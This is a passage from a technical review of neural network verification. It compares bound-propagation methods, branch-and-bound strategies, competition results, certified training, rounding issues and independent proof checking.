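Debona's output ranges don't show the same effect. With 24 neurons per layer, the range narrows by 12% with two hidden layers, 12% with three and 11% with five. With 50 per layer, it narrows by 16% with two hidden layers and 20% with three. However, the networks with two hidden layers came from the Neurify paper, while Brix and Noll trained the deeper ones. The 3 × 24 and 5 × 24 networks are the only pair that differ in depth but not in origin, and the range narrows slightly less on the deeper one.

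The number of neurons per layer has a clearer effect. Among the Neurify paper's three networks with two hidden layers, the narrowing grows from 12% with 24 neurons per layer to 16% with 50 and 25% with 512. Among the networks with three hidden layers, it grows from 12% with 24 to 20% with 50. This may partly explain why CROWN's results differ from Debona's, since the CROWN networks have at least 1,024 neurons per layer.

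Depth does seem to affect the number of subproblems Debona had to examine. The next table orders the networks by how much searching Debona 1.0 needed.

| Hidden layers | Narrowing of output range | Subproblems, 1.0 | Subproblems, 1.1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 12% | 124 | 95 | 23% |
| 3 × 24 | 12% | 396 | 295 | 26% |
| 5 × 24 | 11% | 1,984 | 1,124 | 43% |
| 2 × 50 | 16% | 2,728 | 1,198 | 56% |
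| 3 × 50 | 20% | 3,894 | 1,630 | 58% |

With 24 neurons per layer, the reduction rises from 23% to 43% as the number of hidden layers goes from two to five, even though the initial output ranges narrow by about the same proportion. But the reduction also rises with the size of the search in every row, including from the 5 × 24 network to the shallower 2 × 50 network. This is probably because settling a subproblem early removes all the splits that would have followed, and a longer search has more of these to remove. If so, depth matters here mainly because deeper networks are harder to verify.

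The DeepPoly results add little on this question. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.001, the gap between DeepPoly and DeepZ was 23 percentage points with six hidden layers and 20 with seven or nine, but the networks also differed in neurons per layer.

All these comparisons use one trained network of each size. Two networks of the same size can differ in how easy they are to verify, so a change of one or two percentage points between depths could be due to chance. The increase from 8% to 21% in the CROWN results is harder to attribute to chance, especially since it appears for more than one distance and for every choice of wrong class.

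### Effects of code, training and ε

Running times depend on how a program is written as well as which bounds it uses. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised Fast-Lin and CROWN to more types of layer and handled convolutions directly, instead of converting them to fully connected layers. Its program was up to 17 times as fast as Fast-Lin and 11 times as fast as CROWN, with similar or better bounds. These speedups are much larger than the difference in speed between CROWN and Fast-Lin.

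Differences in implementation may also explain part of DeepPoly's speed on fully connected networks. DeepPoly was several times as fast as DeepZ, even though DeepZ's zonotopes need no more matrix products than DeepPoly's back-substitution with independent lines. Counting matrix products leaves out memory use and the handling of rounding errors, either of which could affect speed more than the multiplications do.

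How a network was trained can change which verifier does best. DeepZ equals or beats DeepPoly mainly on networks trained with DiffAI, which uses the same kind of set as DeepZ. *SoK*, which benchmarked more than 20 approaches, found a stronger effect on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method tailored to CROWN and interval bounds. Those two verifiers certified many images on these networks while others failed. Comparisons on such networks partly measure how well a verifier matches the training method.

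In the same benchmark, complete verifiers did best on relatively small networks. On larger ones, linear bounds usually did best, because complete verifiers were too slow and the other approaches were so loose that they certified almost nothing.

The percentage of images proved robust also depends heavily on ε. Both methods prove nearly all images robust when ε is very small and almost none when it is large, so the gap between them is widest at intermediate values. For example, the table gives upper bounds on robust error at three values of ε for the normally trained MNIST network that Salman and colleagues tested.

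| ε | Fast bounds | Best triangle bounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 8.70 points |
| 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 10.15 points |
| 0.05 | 99.39% | 97.95% | 1.44 points |

Every row uses the same network and the same two methods. DeepPoly's lead of 69% to 46% at ε = 0.01 applies only to that ε. Certified radii avoid this dependence on a single ε because the search finds a separate ε for each image.

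Results from different papers are difficult to combine because they were measured on different hardware. Brix and Noll ran Debona on four sets of problems from the 2020 verification competition. On three of them it settled 186 of 238 inputs, about as many as the leading tools. On the fourth, where each pixel could change by 30% of its full range, it failed on most inputs. Brix and Noll warn against treating these results as a ranking, because the competitors had used very different machines.

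None of the three papers compares two methods with independent bounds. The DeepPoly experiments don't include CROWN, and Debona's main experiments compare it only with Neurify. CROWN and DeepPoly differ only in how they break ties for ReLUs, so their precision on ReLU networks should be nearly identical. Debona's separate ranges could make it somewhat more precise than either.

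## Picking a method for a given verification job

Someone with a time limit can start with the fastest bounds and move to slower ones only if those fail to prove the property. All the bounds are sound, so a positive margin from any of them proves the property.

1. Search for a counterexample with an attack, which follows gradients towards inputs with a lower margin.
2. Compute intervals. They take very little time, and the later steps can start from their ranges.
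3. Compute parallel bounds, with a zonotope or with Fast-Lin's lines.
4. Compute CROWN's or DeepPoly's independent bounds with fixed slopes. They don't always beat the parallel ones, so keep the larger of the two lower bounds.
5. Tune the slopes with α-CROWN.
6. Split the problem into cases with branch and bound.

SuperSimple, the minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, runs only steps 1, 4 and 5. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. A simple attack is therefore enough to refute most false properties, but proving most true ones takes more than a single round of bounds. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the difference.

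### What a failed proof suggests

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An attack finds an input with a negative margin | The property is false | Rerun that input on the network in use, then retrain or prove a weaker property |
| The interval margin is far below zero and most neurons are unstable | Intervals ignore the links between neurons | Linear bounds, starting from the first layers |
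| Fixed slopes leave the margin slightly negative | The slopes don't suit this output | Tune the slopes |
| Tuning stops helping and the margin is still negative | The error comes from relaxing each neuron separately | Split into cases |
| The number of unsettled cases keeps growing | Many neurons are unstable, or the property is almost false | Tighter bounds for each case, or a network that is easier to verify |

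The attack's result also helps interpret a negative bound. Suppose the verifier proves a lower bound of −0.05 and the lowest margin the attack finds is 0.4. The true minimum lies between the two, so modestly tighter bounds may be enough to prove the property. If the attack instead finds a margin of 0.01, the network comes close to violating the property, and only nearly exact bounds can prove that it holds.

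Sometimes bounds are loose because the input region is too large. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* studies a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates every symbol of the signal by the same angle. The paper adds this rotation to the network as a first layer with two inputs, because a separate interval for each symbol would let the symbols rotate by different angles. This lowered the median bound on the reconstruction error by up to 41%, from 0.46 to 0.27 on the largest model.

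### Splitting on neurons

Branch and bound on neurons removes relaxation error one neuron at a time, because a ReLU needs no approximation once the verifier has assumed the sign of its input.

The example with two identical neurons shows why a verifier may also need to split. Both neurons compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, so the output h₁ − h₂ is always 0. Without splitting, no choice of slopes gives a lower bound above −0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the output stays above −0.1.

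It first splits on h₁. In the case x ≥ 0, h₁ equals x, but h₂ still has its old upper line, so the lower bound is

x − 0.5(x + 1) = 0.5x − 0.5.

Over the whole range [−1, 1], the minimum of this formula is −1, which is worse than before the split. It occurs at x = −1, which this case excludes. Akinwande and colleagues point out that a neuron split may fail to tighten linear bounds because ordinary bound propagation cannot use the new constraint.

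β-CROWN's extra term, −βx, brings the constraint in. With β = 0.5, the formula becomes −0.5 for every x, which only restores the bound from before the split. The verifier then splits on h₂ as well. If both neurons are active, the output is x − x = 0. If h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, the formula is x, and β = 1 reduces it to 0. The other two cases also give 0, which completes the proof.

A ReLU network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons, so a search that splits on these neurons must end. Twenty unstable neurons give about a million combinations and sixty give about 10^18, so on larger networks the verifier has to settle most cases long before it has split every unstable neuron.

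The order of the splits matters too. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes rules that estimate how much each split would improve the bound, adjusted for the computation the split would require. For each bound, its verifier, MN-BaB, also takes the input that minimizes the final linear formula as a candidate counterexample and runs it through the network. If the true margin there is negative, the search ends.

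### Splitting on inputs

The verifier can instead divide the input region. In the same example, cutting the range of x at 0 makes both neurons stable in each half. Each half gives a bound of exactly 0, so this takes one split instead of three.

Smaller regions also tighten the lines at neurons that remain nonlinear. For a smooth function such as the sigmoid, halving a neuron's range cuts the largest gap between the curve and its chord to about a quarter. Splitting can therefore prove properties of sigmoid networks, although no finite number of splits removes the error completely.

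Input splitting works best when there are few inputs. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but an image has hundreds of inputs or more. Ferrari and colleagues consider neuron splitting far more efficient for inputs with many dimensions. The zonotope tool PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

Many control problems have only a few inputs. Li and colleagues describe using α,β-CROWN to check Lyapunov functions, whose value falls at every step, proving that a system settles at a target state. The user writes the controller, the system's equations and the Lyapunov function as one program, and the verifier bounds the change in the function's value. The verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes of input values at once on a GPU.

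### When looser bounds are better

When a verifier splits the problem into cases, the best bounds are the ones that minimize total search time. Each extra level of splitting can double the number of cases, so tighter bounds that settle every case two levels earlier leave about a quarter as many. They save time only if each bound takes less than four times as long to compute.

In the 2026 results, Agate, an unfinished tool that uses only intervals and input splitting, proved 85 of the 139 true properties in ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. SuperSimple, which tunes its slopes but doesn't split, proved 54. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, Agate proved 162 of 418 properties and SuperSimple proved 161. Agate had a GPU and SuperSimple didn't, so the comparison isn't exact. Agate proved no properties on the image-classification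 benchmarks it entered.

Tighter bounds are more useful on large networks, where fixing one neuron out of thousands removes only a little of the error. MN-BaB adds joint constraints on several neurons, so each case takes longer to bound but the search needs fewer cases. Ferrari and colleagues report that it raised the share of images proved robust by as much as 28% on difficult networks. Joint constraints are worth trying when a neuron-splitting search keeps growing.

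### How α,β-CROWN combines the steps

α,β-CROWN starts with α-CROWN's tuned bounds. If the property is still unproved, it splits the problem and computes bounds for many cases at once. In each case, it tunes the slopes α and the multipliers β, drops the case if the bound becomes positive, and splits it again otherwise.

Both kinds of parameters enter the same step of back-substitution. Let a be the coefficient of a neuron's output. Leaving out the joint constraints in the formula that Ferrari and colleagues give, the coefficient of the neuron's input is

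a·d + β·σ.

The slope d is 1 if the verifier has fixed the neuron as active and 0 if it has fixed the neuron as inactive. If the neuron is still unstable, d is α when a is positive and u/(u − l) when a is negative. The sign σ is −1 for an active split, 1 for an inactive split and 0 for no split.

The current tool now also uses cutting planes, which are linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values, and can split on nonlinear functions other than ReLUs. For smaller networks, it can pass its tuned ranges to an exact mixed-integer solver. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool's developers describe that year's main addition, Clip-and-Verify, and say it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when checking neural Lyapunov functions.

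### The competition results

In the competition, the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum scores were 1,600 and 2,400.

| Tool | Main approach | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Independent lines with tuned slopes, plus splitting | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| vibecheck | Zonotopes and tuned slopes, plus splitting | – | 2,278.6 |
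| PyRAT | Zonotopes, plus splitting | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic solver combined with bounds on the network | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets, which resemble zonotopes with extra constraints | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, plus splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting | – | 665.3 |

Kaulen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bounds computed on GPUs, combined with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026. α,β-CROWN earned about 98% of the available points in both years.

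The lower rankings depend partly on penalties. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties in 2026 for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 86 of them on safeNLP. If it had returned "unknown" in those cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

Debona did not enter in either year, and Brix and Noll's test on the 2020 problems was outside the official ranking.

### Where zonotopes still compete

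PyRAT solved as many problems as α,β-CROWN on several benchmarks with small networks or few inputs, but did much worse on large image classifiers and on Lyapunov functions. The table shows how many problems each tool solved in 2026.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Approximated controllers (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shifted handwritten digits | 72 | 72 | 72 |
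| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 110 |
| Lyapunov functions | 80 | 80 | 8 |

PyRAT can also be slightly faster than α,β-CROWN on small problems. It took 1.1 to 2.1 seconds on each of the first 14 ACAS Xu problems, while α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.4. CORA solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems but none of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet ones.

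Shared noise variables also help with properties that involve more than one network. When two networks receive the same input, their zonotopes contain the same input variables, so subtracting one output from the other cancels common terms. PyRAT's developers say this let the tool handle the relations between inputs and networks that the competition's new file format allows. On 50 ACAS Xu problems available only in that format, PyRAT solved 40, vibecheck 38 and α,β-CROWN all 50.

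Parallel bounds remain common in reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach over time. If the state x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller subtracts ReLU(x) from it, the next state, x − ReLU(x), lies between −1 and 0.

- Intervals give [−2, 1].
- A zonotope gives 0.5x − 0.25 − 0.25e, where e is a new noise variable, so the range is [−1, 0.5].

The zonotope's expression still contains x, so the next time step can cancel more terms.

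CORA represents both the controller network and the machine's equations with polynomial zonotopes, which generalise zonotopes by also allowing noise variables to be multiplied together. According to Akinwande and colleagues, this lets CORA analyse the two jointly but restricts the methods it can use on the network. CROWN-Reach analyses the network and the equations separately, so it handles larger networks but has to connect two different kinds of bounds. CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' own tool, propagates its tunable bounds on the equations together with the network's bounds.

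### Training a network that is easier to verify

If every method runs out of time, it may be easier to change the network. Certified training does this by minimising a loss based on the proven margin instead of the margin on a single input. Intervals are the loosest bounds, but training with them often produces networks with more provable robustness than training with tighter linear bounds.

One explanation is that some tight bounds change abruptly as training adjusts the weights. Consider CROWN's lower bound on a single ReLU's output:

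| Range of the input | CROWN | Parallel line | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.01, 1] | 0 | −0.5025 | 0 |
| [−1, 1.01] | −1 | −0.5025 | 0 |

A tiny change in the range switches CROWN's slope from 0 to 1 and lowers the bound by 1, while the other two bounds barely change. Gradients describe only small, smooth changes, so they don't capture this jump. A second explanation is that tighter bounds often depend on the weights in a more complicated way, which makes the loss harder to minimise. The parallel line avoids the jump but may not avoid this second problem.

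Recent practice still relies on intervals. A 2026 competition benchmark contains six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which combines adversarial examples with interval bounds. The benchmark's designer describes the networks as state-of-the-art for certified robustness. CORA can train networks with zonotopes instead, and another benchmark includes networks trained this way, networks trained with intervals, and networks trained normally.

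Even networks trained for certification can be hard to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, where every pixel could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. It proved that the standard network was both correct and robust on 66.04% of the images, and ran out of time on 6.58%. On a wider version of the network, the figures were 60.28% and 14.33%. The true share of images on which the network is correct and robust is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust.

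Training a network with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of input change, also helps. In the radio study, this reduced the computed constant from 215.6 to 25.5 and the proven limit on the average reconstruction error from above 1 to 0.08.

### Rounding errors

DeepPoly's implementation accounts for rounding, but the original Fast-Lin code does not. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but their 2026 description doesn't extend this guarantee to GPUs. Rounding is unlikely to change a result with a margin of 0.3, but it might change one with a margin of 0.0000001. A calculation with such a small margin is worth repeating with higher precision or outward rounding.

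Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10^(−6). More counterexamples were valid with the tolerance, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong. Penalties for SobolBox, a sampling-based tool, rose from 55 to 437, and nnenum overtook NNV.

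The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs, because enlarging the input region can turn a true property into a false one. The organisers ran each counterexample through a fixed version of the same software. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 10^(−4), the tool still received full points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof.

### Checking the result independently

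A user can check a counterexample by running it through the network in different software. A proof is harder to check because no single run can confirm it. Bugs in the verifier are a risk, as Debona's tests showed when Neurify twice wrongly answered "no adversarial example".

One simple check is to run many random inputs through the network and confirm that every neuron's value stays within its computed range. The verifier ACT includes such a check. A value outside its range proves there is a bug, but the code may still be wrong even if every value passes.

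Benchmarks with known answers provide another test. SAT ReLU converts 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on it and CORA received one. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and SuperSimple found none, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a property is true. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the year.

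A high competition score doesn't guarantee soundness either. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and may report that a property holds without proving it. It still received full marks on LinearizeNN, where 59 of the 60 properties are true. A wrong "holds" may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Running a second verifier with a different code base and different bounds reduces this risk. This may be especially useful for tools like vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, although vibecheck received no penalties in 2026.

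The strongest check is a proof that a separate, simpler program can verify. *Certified but Private* presents PANDA, a system that produces such proofs for CROWN's bounds while keeping the network's weights secret. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof took 5 minutes and checking it took 10 seconds. PANDA replaces real numbers with scaled integers, so its proof applies to the integer calculation. The user still has to make sure that this calculation matches the network in use.

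The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring them whenever a tool reports that a property holds.
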